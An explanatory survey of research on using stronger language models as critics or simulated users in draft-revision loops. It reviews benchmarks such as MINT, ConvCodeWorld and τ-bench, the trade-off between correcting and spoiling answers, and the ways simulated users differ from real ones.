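# Critique models in place of user feedback, and the bias of models that correct themselves

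## How a draft is refined by criticism, and the case for a model critic

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often gets something wrong in its first answer to a request. Refinement by criticism can improve that answer without retraining the model. A critic points out what is wrong with the draft, and the model uses the criticism to write a new version. In everyday use the critic is the user, who might reply that a total looks off or that a requirement is missing. But users are slow and expert users are expensive, so researchers and developers often have a second model write the criticism, usually a stronger one than the model that wrote the draft. Whether a model can replace the user as critic depends on several assumptions, any one of which can fail while the others hold.

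### The loop

The procedure has three roles. A generator writes the first draft. A critic, or critique model, reads the task and the draft and writes what is wrong with the draft. A reviser then rewrites the draft after reading the critique. In a compact notation, close to the one that Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) use in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, the steps are:

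y₀ = G(x)  →  f = C(x, y₀)  →  y₁ = R(x, y₀, f)

Here x is the task, y₀ the first draft, f the critique and y₁ the revised draft. G, C and R may be three different models or one model under three different instructions, and very often the reviser is the same model as the generator.

One of Yang and colleagues' tasks is to plan a day of meetings. The traveller must see Ronald for 75 minutes between 9:30 and 11:30, and Nancy for 30 minutes between 11:15 and 12:00. The generator's draft put Ronald at 9:30 to 10:30 and Nancy at 10:50 to 11:20. A critic replied in two sentences that Ronald's meeting lasted only 60 minutes and that Nancy's fell outside the hours when she was free. That reply is the whole of f, and the reviser has to work out a corrected timetable from its ordinary prose.

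The loop can repeat, with y₁ sent to the critic in place of y₀. In most versions the reviser is given the whole history, so yₜ₊₁ depends on the task and every earlier draft and critique. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee et al., 2025) uses the same formula to describe a conversation between a model and an expert user. The user's message has the same place in the formula as the critic's, so replacing one with the other takes little engineering.

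The simplest way to end the loop is to fix the number of rounds. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) take eight separate attempts at each maths problem, put each through four rounds of criticism and correction, and choose an answer by a vote among the eight results. When the critic detects no error, it confirms the draft so that the correction step can leave it unchanged. Alternatively, a stopping rule can end the loop, for instance as soon as the critic finds no more errors. The critic then also determines when the draft is good enough. If it misses an error, the loop stops too early, and if it raises a false alarm (a critique that reports a fault where there is none), the reviser goes back to work on a sound draft.

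A critic prompt printed in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume the answer is right or wrong, to flag only a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and to ignore style. It also forbids the critic from writing a new answer, which keeps criticism separate from revision.

The one-model version of the loop goes back to *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which the model wrote, criticised and revised for up to four rounds with no extra training. *Self-Refine* reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same model's first drafts on seven tasks, though almost none in mathematics.

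### How much a critique reveals

Critiques differ in how much they give away. Suppose a model has to price an order of 24 pens at 3 euros each, with 20% off the pens and 5 euros for delivery, and writes:

- Line 1: 24 × 3 = 72
- Line 2: 20% of 72 = 14.40
- Line 3: 72 + 14.40 = 86.40
- Line 4: 86.40 + 5 = 91.40

The right total is 62.60. Four critiques of this draft, from the least informative to the most:

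| What the critique gives | Example |
|---|---|
| That the answer is wrong | "Your answer is incorrect." |
| What the problem is | "The discount has made the pens dearer." |
| Where it is | "The discount goes wrong in line 3." |
| How to fix it | "In line 3, subtract 14.40 from 72 instead of adding it." |

A critique that reaches the third row locates the error but doesn't necessarily correct it. Much of the argument for model critics concerns these error-locating critiques, because they leave the repair to the reviser.

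Researchers divide feedback into slightly different grades. Heickal and Lan (2024), in *Generating Feedback-Ladders for Logical Errors in Programming using Large Language Models*, use five steps for students' faulty programs: a verdict, a test case on which the program fails, a hint about the faulty idea, the location, and the edit. Because their purpose is teaching, they value the vaguer steps, which leave the student more to think through. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compare three grades and do not treat location as a separate one. For meeting summaries, *What's Wrong?* (2024) starts with a short note on the type of error and why it counts as one, with fuller explanations or suggested rewrites as optional additions. Madaan and colleagues asked their critic for feedback that was "specific", naming the phrases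 to change, and "actionable", naming a change likely to help. This corresponds to the last two rows of the table combined.

More detailed criticism usually improves a draft more. When Madaan and colleagues replaced their detailed critiques with generic ones on a task of reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT's score fell from 43.2 to 31.2. But the verdict alone can provide much of the benefit. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark on which models construct graphs to a specification, gave GPT-4o-mini three rounds of revision with different amounts of feedback. A plain pass or fail produced 75% of the improvement that the most detailed feedback produced. The model could rely on that verdict because it came from a program that checked the specification. A verdict from a critic that is often mistaken would help much less, and a detailed critique from such a critic contains more that can be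 wrong.

Each row of the table also does not necessarily include the information in the row above it. A critic can point to a line without saying what is wrong with it. *FLARE* (2026), a study of code repair, tested these two kinds of information separately and together. With the smaller of its two search budgets, revision solved 50.9% of the problems in one benchmark when the model received only the line marked as suspicious by a diagnostic step, 50.3% when it received only the results of running the program, and 54.9% when it received both.

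### Where the criticism comes from

In the strict sense, self-correction is refinement in which one model writes, criticises and revises a draft with no outside information. Self-Refine is the standard example. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more broadly, to include refinement with tools, and calls the strict case "intrinsic".

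Everything else is external feedback. It may come from a user, another model, or a test or tool, such as a program that runs the code, a search engine or a proof checker. Tools are attractive because a failed test is a fact about the draft, not a model's opinion. But *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can receive an accurate error report and still misjudge what caused the error, and that this kind of feedback exists only where something can check the answer. A condolence letter, for example, can't be tested this way.

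Kamoi and colleagues found that, up to 2024, most research on criticism by another model had either used small, specially trained critics to correct large commercial models or set models of similar ability to debate one another. Those results do not necessarily apply when a strong general-purpose model criticises a weaker one.

Whether the critic is informed matters more than which model it is. An informed critic has seen the reference answer, or some other source of truth that the generator lacks. Many experiments that use a model in place of a user rely on an informed critic. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), the critic receives the correct answer and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. It must say which steps were wrong or how to reach the answer, without revealing it. Choi and colleagues use a similar setup, in which a model that "stands in for the human experts" sees the correct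 answer, points to the earliest critical error and suggests a fix. A later step removes any leak of the answer.

Kamoi and colleagues call set-ups that depend on the correct answer unrealistic, because in real use nobody has that answer. This is a fair objection to claims of self-correction, but it applies less clearly to a critic that stands in for a user, since a real user may well know things the generator does not, such as what the program is for. Experiments with an informed critic are good evidence of what a reviser does with good criticism, but they don't show that a critic without the answer would produce criticism of that quality.

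### Counting repairs and damage

Revision can spoil a good draft as well as mend a bad one, so a fair count needs both. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sorts every question by whether the answer was right before revision and whether it was right afterwards. Of the four combinations only two affect the score:

net change = (wrong answers made right − right answers made wrong) / number of questions

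Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, revised its own answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short texts. It corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones, so accuracy fell by 1.1 points. This net change was small even though revision switched 281 answers between right and wrong. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school maths problems, correcting 381 answers and spoiling 44. Those 44 were 19% of the answers that had been right before revision.

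The same behaviour can help one generator and hurt another. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, works with two rates: the correction rate c, which is the share of wrong drafts that revision repairs, and the corruption rate γ, the share of right drafts that it spoils. If p₀ is the share of drafts that were right at the start, then

net change = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

Revision raises accuracy only if the correction rate c is greater than γp₀/(1 − p₀), where γ is the corruption rate and p₀ is the share of drafts that are already right. When 75% of drafts are right, the correction rate has to be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95% it has to be more than nineteen times, so if revision spoils more than about one right answer in nineteen, even fixing every wrong answer would not make up for the loss. False alarms therefore do more harm as generators improve, because more of the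 drafts that reach the critic are already right.

Many published results give only the accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to work out how many answers the model repaired and how many it spoiled. Reitich shows this using figures that Huang and colleagues published in 2024 for GPT-4 on 200 maths problems. Self-correction lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so the model may have repaired anywhere from none to nine of them and spoiled anywhere from eight to seventeen others. A second procedure, which used the correct answers to decide which drafts to revise, raised the score to 195. It never revised a right answer, so it must have repaired exactly four answers and spoiled none. Access to the correct answers therefore helps partly by preventing the system from revising drafts that are already right.

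Some tasks, such as writing dialogue, have outputs that can't simply be marked right or wrong. For these, Madaan and colleagues asked people to choose between outputs without knowing how each was produced, and also used GPT-4 as a substitute judge. In such studies, a model may replace people both as the critic and as the judge of whether the criticism helped.

### The argument for a stronger critic in the user's place

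The first argument for a model critic is that experts have limited time. Choi and colleagues ran a study with 15 human experts, each of whom spent up to 90 minutes on it. Their automated experiments included 500 hard maths problems with ten rounds of revision, which can require 5,000 critiques for a single generator on a single benchmark. No research group could easily get that many from experts, and a company that wants every draft criticised before a customer sees it would need even more.

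The generator could criticise its own drafts, so the cost of user feedback does not by itself justify a second model. The usual objection to self-criticism is that it is circular. Tayal and colleagues note that when an error comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback cannot identify what is missing, and other researchers add that a model may overrate its own work. A stronger second model should have fewer such gaps and would not be judging its own work.

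An experiment by Reitich gives some support to the preference for a stronger helper. Two models attempted the same 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then after seeing the other's worked solutions. The weaker Mistral model's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it saw Llama 3.2's solutions, while Llama 3.2's fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when it saw Mistral's. However, these were complete solutions, and a critique that only locates an error gives the reviser far less to copy.

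Set out in full, the argument for putting a stronger critic in the user's place has five premises:

1. The critic says what a user would say.
2. Pointing to the error is enough for the model to fix it.
3. The model cannot do this for itself without bias.
4. The critic's criticism is reliable.
5. The reviser acts on it.

The first and fourth premises differ because a critic can correctly identify a fault that no user would have mentioned, and it can accurately imitate a user's complaint that is mistaken. The second premise is about whether a reviser can fix an error once given its location, whereas the fifth is about whether it does so in practice, without ignoring the critique or damaging the rest of the draft. The case for a separate critic depends on the third premise. If it is false, a developer might get the same benefit from the generator alone, and the stronger model would be worth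 its price only if it had more knowledge. The following sections test each premise in turn.

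## A model in the user's place

The argument's first premise is that a critic's feedback matches what a user would write. Researchers have built two kinds of model to write the message that follows a draft, and papers often call both simulated users. A user simulator imitates a human user in a conversation, and its makers judge it by how closely its messages resemble those of real users. They judge a critic by whether the next draft improves, so evidence that a critic helps does not show that it resembles a user.

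### Likeness and usefulness

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses likeness to a real user as the reward for training a simulator. A language model judge reads the user's history and scores how hard it is to tell a generated reply from the user's own. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares a set of simulated conversations as a whole with about 1,000 real ones, because each simulated conversation can look plausible while the set differs from what real users write. Neither paper's score depends on whether the chatbot's next answer is better.

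A critic's usefulness is hard to measure because a model that gets another attempt often improves without any criticism. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) let models retry olympiad-level maths problems up to ten times. Accuracy rose by 20.7 points on average without comments, and by 36.9 points with comments from the best available critic for each model. More than half of the improvement would therefore have happened without a critic, and only the remaining 16.2 points can be credited to the criticism.

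A reply can meet one of the two standards but not the other, as in the previous section's order of 24 pens, where the draft added the discount instead of subtracting it. A customer might well reply, "That's more than I expected, can you check?" This sounds like a real customer, but it leaves the model to find the error. A critic might reply that line 3 should subtract 14.40 from 72, not add it. That would almost certainly get the draft corrected, but few customers check a chatbot's arithmetic line by line.

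Realistic replies can be even weaker as critiques. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for judging how simulated users react to a chatbot's failures. In one example, the user writes only "i asked for bullet points." In another, the user repeats a requirement that the chatbot ignored, without complaining. A third user, after a refusal, asks how to change an IP address. The prompt labels this change of subject as feedback on the refusal. That is a reasonable reading of the user's mood, but a reviser could do very little with the reply.

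### How MINT works

MINT is an early benchmark in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, plays the user. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reduced 29,307 problems from eight existing test sets to 586, mainly by dropping those that the weaker GPT-3.5 could finish quickly. The final set has 316 reasoning questions, many of them mathematical; 136 programming problems; and 134 tasks in a text-only household simulator, such as finding a lettuce, washing it and putting it on the dining table. A program can check the result of each problem.

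The model under test has at most five turns per problem. In each turn it either runs some Python code and reads the output, or proposes an answer, and it may propose only two answers. There are two versions of the user:

- The "lazy user" explains nothing. If the first proposed answer does not match the known one, the model receives the message "Your answer is wrong." This corresponds to a person who can't solve the problem but can see that the result is not what they wanted.
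- The "patient teacher" is GPT-4, which reads the exchange so far and adds a written comment after each turn. The model still receives the same verdicts on its answers.

Wang and colleagues measured the gain from written feedback as the success rate with the patient teacher minus the success rate with the lazy user. Both conditions allow five turns, so the extra attempts that complicate many other studies can't explain the difference. The lazy user also tells the model when its answer is wrong, so the gain measures what GPT-4's comments add to that verdict.

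Across the other models tested, the gain ranged from about 2 to 17 percentage points. GPT-3.5 rose from 36.2% to 51.4%. The exception was GPT-4, which fell from 69.5% to 68.8% when given its own comments. These models are long outdated, but later benchmarks adopted the design.

The gains varied widely between tasks. A small version of CodeLLaMA, an open model from Meta, improved the most on average, by 17.2 points, but it gained 45.5 points on the household tasks and only 9.2 on reasoning and 8.1 on programming. In the household simulator, an early wrong move can ruin everything after it, so a well-timed comment helps a great deal.

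The timing of the comments mattered about as much as their content. In a further test with GPT-3.5, comments from GPT-4 after every turn raised the success rate by 15.1 points. The gain fell to 4.1 points when GPT-4 commented only on proposed answers, and to 2.7 when it commented after every turn but could only say good or bad. The larger gain therefore depended on useful comments at each intermediate step. Most users react only to a finished answer, so the 4.1-point gain is more relevant to them, although it comes from one model and a set-up that allowed only two answers.

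### What GPT-4 was told

In the instructions in its appendix, MINT describes GPT-4 as an expert who evaluates an assistant, compares its role to a teacher's, and tells it to guide the assistant without giving the answer away. MINT does not ask GPT-4 to behave like a user. Whatever the benchmark calls this role, it is a critic's by the definitions above.

The same instructions contain a slot for the correct solution, with a warning not to disclose it. In the standard setting the slot reads "NOT GIVEN", so GPT-4 worked without the reference answer, unlike the critics in many later experiments. But it did receive the checker's verdicts. When the checker rejected an answer, GPT-4 only had to work out what was wrong.

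One printed example shows how much the checker's verdict can matter. The task was to find the product of the three roots of x³ − 3x − 5 = 0, which is 5. GPT-3.5 used the correct formula, minus the constant term divided by the leading coefficient, but took the constant as 5 instead of −5 and so got −5. GPT-4 rated this answer "GOOD" and recommended submitting it. GPT-4 reported a mistake only after the checker had rejected the answer, and it wrongly located the mistake in the formula. Its replacement was the same formula in a more general notation, but this time GPT-4 filled in the constant as −5. GPT-3.5 copied the calculation and got the right answer.

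Wang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 the reference solution. Its comments became more useful for programming, where GPT-3.5's gain rose from 9.6 to 18.4 points, and for reasoning, where it rose from 13.4 to 16.9. On the household tasks, a gain of 24.6 points turned into a loss of 9.0, probably because the reference solution lists one particular sequence of actions and GPT-4 gave poor feedback when GPT-3.5 took a different route. The same problem could arise in any task with many acceptable results, including most writing.

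### GPT-4's comments against people's

Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could replace people in giving feedback. They took 113 conversations from the benchmark, cut each off at a random turn, and had two annotators write the next piece of feedback as if they were talking to ChatGPT. Two other annotators then compared each human comment with GPT-4's at the same point.

| Which comment is better? | More helpful | More human-like |
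|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's | 54.9% | 22.1% |
| Both equally | 36.3% | 69.9% |
| The human one | 8.8% | 8.0% |

Adding the first two rows shows that GPT-4's feedback was at least as helpful as human feedback in 91.2% of cases. GPT-4 and the human annotators worked from the same conversation history, which included verdicts on the answers. GPT-4 had no reference solution, so its good ratings can't be explained by its having seen the correct answer. But the ratings don't show that it would do equally well if nobody had marked the answers first.

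GPT-3.5 then continued each conversation with one or the other comment. It succeeded in 38 of 113 conversations (33.6%) after GPT-4's feedback and in 37 (32.7%) after human feedback. These results make a very large advantage for either kind of feedback unlikely, but a difference of several percentage points could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

Although the raters preferred GPT-4's comment about six times as often as the human one, the two sets of comments led to almost the same number of correct answers. Perhaps GPT-4's comments were clearer or more thorough in ways that made no difference to GPT-3.5's answers. A helpfulness rating is a person's guess about what will help the model, so the model's next draft is a better test of a comment.

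On tasks with known answers, readers rated GPT-4's advice at least as helpful as that of paid annotators. This doesn't show that GPT-4 asks for what users would ask for, because "helpful" meant likely to help the model succeed at the task, and the test set had already defined success. The annotators had not chosen the problems and had no use for the answers. Someone who has asked for a speech or a travel plan decides what counts as success, and may change their mind on seeing the draft. The ratings for "human-like" don't show it either, because they concern how the comments are worded. Wang and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may be a poor substitute in tasks such as policy-making, which depend on value judgements.

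Cost is a much stronger argument for using a model. Annotators took an average of 96 seconds to write a comment, which comes to about $90 per 100 comments at average American wages. Running the whole benchmark on one model with GPT-4 writing the comments cost about $100, roughly 7% of the cost with human annotators. The saving depends on the choice of critic, since most of the other models tried in GPT-4's place helped GPT-3.5 only slightly or made it worse.

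### Novices and experts

Users differ in how much they know, but MINT has only one kind of teacher. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) varies the commentator's expertise. It has 1,140 Python programming problems and allows up to ten rounds of revision. After each failed attempt, the model receives compiler messages and, depending on the setting, test results and a written comment by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4o writes either as a novice, who mostly repeats the error messages and adds a guess, or as an expert, who says what is wrong with the code and how to change it. The nine settings combine three options for tests (none, some or all) with three for comments (none, novice or expert).

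The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten rounds in some of these settings, for GPT-4o and for the small Llama-3.1-8B.

| Feedback | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 50.8 | 31.4 |
| Novice, no tests | 50.8 | 31.7 |
| All tests, no comment | 67.6 | 40.0 |
| All tests and novice | 69.6 | 51.8 |
| Expert, no tests | 82.3 | 80.9 |

The novice is useless on its own, because code that compiles gives it no error message to repeat. Combined with test results, its feedback adds 2 points for GPT-4o but almost 12 for the small model, which evidently needs the test output put into plain words. Sometimes this does not help either. In one printed case, the novice pasted in two long error reports and suggested that there was "an issue with the socket connection", and GPT-4 returned practically the same program.

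The expert's results are far better, partly because GPT-4o writes the expert comments by comparing the draft with the correct reference code. Most programmers who ask a model for code do not have a finished solution to compare it with. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of programming expertise from the effect of having the answer.

Han and colleagues checked whether the expert gave the answer away. They counted a leak when a comment mentioned the reference code, and found this in 2.5% of cases. This definition is narrow, because it misses comments that supply the repair without mentioning the reference code. One comment that they print as an acceptable example tells the model to replace a faulty instruction and spells out the corrected one in full.

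The expert comments also don't read like anything a user would type. In the example that GPT-4o received as a pattern, a short function sorts a list in the wrong direction. A real programmer would probably write that the list comes out backwards, but the sample comment has five numbered points with headings, including a comparison of the theoretical running times of two sorting methods, and a closing summary.

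A small human evaluation in the same study measured this difference. Two evaluators rated simulated expert comments and real users' feedback from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. They judged 55% of the simulated comments helpful, against 35% of the real ones, and 25% of the simulated comments similar to a human expert's, against 30% of the real ones. All four figures are multiples of five, which suggests a small sample, so the 5-point difference in similarity may be due to chance. Still, the simulated comments were rated more helpful without being rated more like an expert's. The real feedback also scored low on both measures, so a critic that imitated it faithfully would often be a poor critic.

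Using a model is again cheaper than using people. GPT-4o wrote 15,905 comments for the weakest model tested, which needed the most help, at a cost of 215 dollars. Han and colleagues estimate that human annotators would have cost about 14,792 dollars.

### Stand-ins for the user in 2026

More recent work uses the same arrangement for training. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) turns maths problems with known answers into conversations between a student model and a teacher model. When the student's answer is wrong, the teacher comments on it and the student tries again. Training rewards the student only if it reaches the correct answer before the turns run out. After this training, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard maths problems when both received feedback. The teacher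 can be the same model as the student, because its advantage comes from seeing the reference solution.

Klissarov and colleagues describe the set-up as an effective approximation of the corrections that users give. That seems fair for a user who knows the right answer to a maths problem, but the paper's own example of an everyday correction is a user who reads a long explanation and replies "be concise". One commercial model shortened the explanation, while another promised to be brief in future and left the text unchanged. Reference solutions don't show that this user wanted a shorter text, so a teacher that works from them would have no basis for requesting one.

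The benchmark in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use. It tests systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each question comes with an expert's list of points that a good report should cover. A model checks the draft against the list, picks a missing point at random, and phrases it as a user's request. Requests about layout start from 21 typical examples, such as asking for bullet points or a short summary. Human annotators gave the requests scores close to the maximum for how natural they sounded, how specific they were to the draft and whether the system could act on them.

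But a message can sound natural and still ask for something the user would not have asked for. Here the request comes from the expert's list, and the model supplies only the wording. Because the choice is random, every missing point is equally likely to come up, while a real reader would raise whatever bothered them most and might never notice the rest. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback can also be ambiguous or contradictory, unlike their simulated requests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared simulators that do aim to behave like real users against 451 real participants, and found the simulators too cooperative and too positive.

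## What real users say that a critic does not

User feedback mixes two kinds of content, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues illustrate with a user who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe and then replies that it should be vegan. Some feedback concerns errors that any competent reader could find by comparing the draft with the request, such as a sum that doesn't add up. The rest, like the vegan reply, provides facts about what the user wants or knows and has not yet said. A stronger critic should find more of the errors, but it reads the same request the generator did and the resulting recipe, so it can't tell from them that the user wants a vegan dish.

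A critic can still guess what a user would ask for, and Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, measured how often models guess correctly. The test set holds 1,136 real ChatGPT conversations in which the user asked for a change to a piece of code, an email or some other text. Each model read the conversation up to that point and made five guesses at the request. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, guessed correctly at least once in 47% of cases. Its success rate was 57% when the request added no information to the conversation, for example when the user wanted an error fixed or the text shortened, but only 18% when the request added information. In one request of the second kind, the assistant had polished an email asking for a training session, and the user then wanted to add that the session could take place during the team's regular Monday meeting.

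Stronger models guess better. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 13% on requests without new information and 1% on requests with it. But all the predictors Kikuta tried, pooled together, covered only 30% of the requests with new information. A critic's task is also harder than theirs, because every conversation in the test set contained a request for a change, whereas in ordinary use many users want nothing changed.

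*SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions from 707 code repositories, sorts programmers' objections to coding agents into corrections (where the user supplies missing information or redirects the approach), rejections of the work, and reports that the work is broken. A test could reveal many of the reported failures, but it could not supply a correction that depends on something only the programmer knows.

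Sometimes users haven't yet worked out what they want when the critic reads the draft. *Beyond expert users* (2026) models users who form their preferences during the conversation. Five language models recommended products to these users. All five did well when they were given the user's full preferences, but none did as well through conversation. A critic that sees only the opening request has even less information about what the user wants.

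### Revising with and without the user's complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback contains information that a reviser could not work out alone. They used planted errors, for which they knew the right answer, and complaints from real conversations.

For the planted errors they took 500 demanding requests about programming, maths and logic, with answers by OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then spoiled each answer in four ways, changing as little as possible:

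- It swapped cause and effect, so that higher interest rates caused inflation when the original had inflation causing the higher rates.
- It left out a crucial detail. A database command that deleted inactive accounts became one that deleted every account.
- It replaced a name with a related but wrong one, such as the wrong programming library.
- It reversed a piece of logic, so that an installation would go ahead only if the user was not an administrator.

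This gave 2,000 faulty drafts. For each one, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote a complaint that included the correction, in the style of a short message typed on a phone. Because it had planted the error, it was an informed critic.

The real complaints came from ShareLM, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. One model picked out the messages in which users objected to an answer, and Gemini 3 Flash kept only the objections that would apply to anyone asking the same question. This removed the vegan pasta objection and requests for a different tone. 47.9% of the objections remained, so by this count slightly more than half of users' objections were personal. A human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these decisions.

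Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised every draft twice, once using the complaint and once following only a general instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was given the complaint and judged whether each revision had addressed it. In a separate comparison, it saw both revisions without the complaint and chose which was better. The last column of the table covers only drafts that the reviser fixed with the complaint but not without it, so the judge had a clear right choice.

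| Reviser and type of complaint | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

When the complaints were real, feedback raised the large reviser's fix rate by 19 points and the small one's by 27. Users' complaints are evidently useful even after a filter has removed everything personal. However, the claim in the paper's title that models "can not detect" the signal in user feedback is too strong for most of these cases, because the large reviser fixed 70% of the real issues without a complaint. The experiment also compares users' complaints only with no complaint, not with criticism from a second model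 that has read the draft. A good critic might have raised many of the same issues.

The judge's choices come closest to testing this, because the judge is a strong model that tries to pick the better answer without seeing the user's feedback. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's revision made without feedback 63% of the time. It could recognize errors when little else differed, choosing o3's original answers over the spoiled versions at least 96% of the time. It went wrong when the two texts differed in many ways at once. Revisions made without feedback contained more style changes, and the judge seems to have rewarded the polish.

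Ability also played a part. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions, it chose the fixed version in 87.7% of cases where it could have repaired the draft unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint. A model is apparently worse at recognising a repair it could not have made, which is a bad sign for a critic that must first notice the fault.

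The figures for real complaints are much less reliable than those for planted errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the issue with those of human annotators. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. When a user writes just "that is incorrect", nobody can check whether the revision fixed the problem. The low agreement also makes the 34% and 54% in the last column less reliable, because the same verdicts determined which drafts counted as fixed by feedback alone. Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been sound choices. The 54.6% for planted errors is more reliable, and it still means that the judge failed to pick the correct answer in almost half of those cases.

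### Simulated customers against real ones

A developer could supply the missing facts by telling a model who the user is and what they want. Two studies from 2026 did this for customer service and found that models still behaved differently from people given the same instructions. Both used τ-bench, a test in which a customer with a written goal, such as returning an order, talks to an AI agent that can look up and change the shop's records.

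*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by volunteering details early and rarely complaining. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote a short message in 1.0% of turns, compared with 29.0% for people. When the agent failed, a real customer might write "This is ridiculous", while a simulated one would politely try another approach, such as offering its email address.

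An index from 0 to 100 combines these habits with the agent's success rate and the customers' ratings. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably more lifelike. Rewriting the instructions did not help much. In a small trial, a prompt based on the study's findings moved some of GPT-5-mini's habits closer to people's, but the model's overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

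GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall rating was too high by 18%. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. A critic with this bias would report an unfinished task but miss much of what annoys customers about the conversation.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulators represent some people better than others. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. In the United States they compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

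| US participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45.2% | 15.1 points |
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The last column gives the average difference between the agent's success with people and with simulated users on tasks of the same difficulty. The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse, and the simulators also predicted its success with them less accurately. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the agent's success rate fell to 33.4%. For participants under 35, the only age group recruited outside the United States, the difference was 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English. On the full set of retail tasks, replacing one Claude model with a newer one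 as the simulated customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

Part of the gap probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They graded difficulty by five runs with a simulated user, then compared people's results with those same runs. If all five runs of a task failed, people could only match or improve on that result. This can't explain the difference between the two dialect groups, because both faced the same pool of tasks.

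Seshadri and colleagues also found that real users were more often to blame for failed conversations than simulated users were. They examined 45 failures of each type and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of those with people, compared with 40.0% of those with simulators. Real participants misread their instructions or carried out only part of them. A model that simulated users faithfully would have to make these mistakes too, which would be undesirable in a critic.

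Participants in both studies acted out goals that someone else had written. The comparison therefore covers how people pursue and express a goal, but not the goals they would have brought themselves. A critic that also had to infer those goals would probably resemble real users less than these simulators did.

### Objecting to an answer, and believing it

Simulated users may also object to different things than real users do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user believed, and compared the user's next message with one written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, while the simulator objected after 27.1% of each.

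GPT-6 Luna, which simulated the users, reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right. It objected 16.2% of the time when the chatbot endorsed a belief that a judge model considered correct, and 58.1% of the time when the judge considered the belief incorrect. Real users objected 7.2% and 12.2% of the time. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, and the chatbot agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulator, which was supposed to hold the same belief, explained why the argument fails.

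That reply would have been a good critique, but it was a poor imitation of the user, who had no idea that anything was wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were closer to real users. They adjusted to being contradicted about as much as real users did, although they objected far more often overall. Models supplied all the labels in this study, including the verdicts on correctness, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

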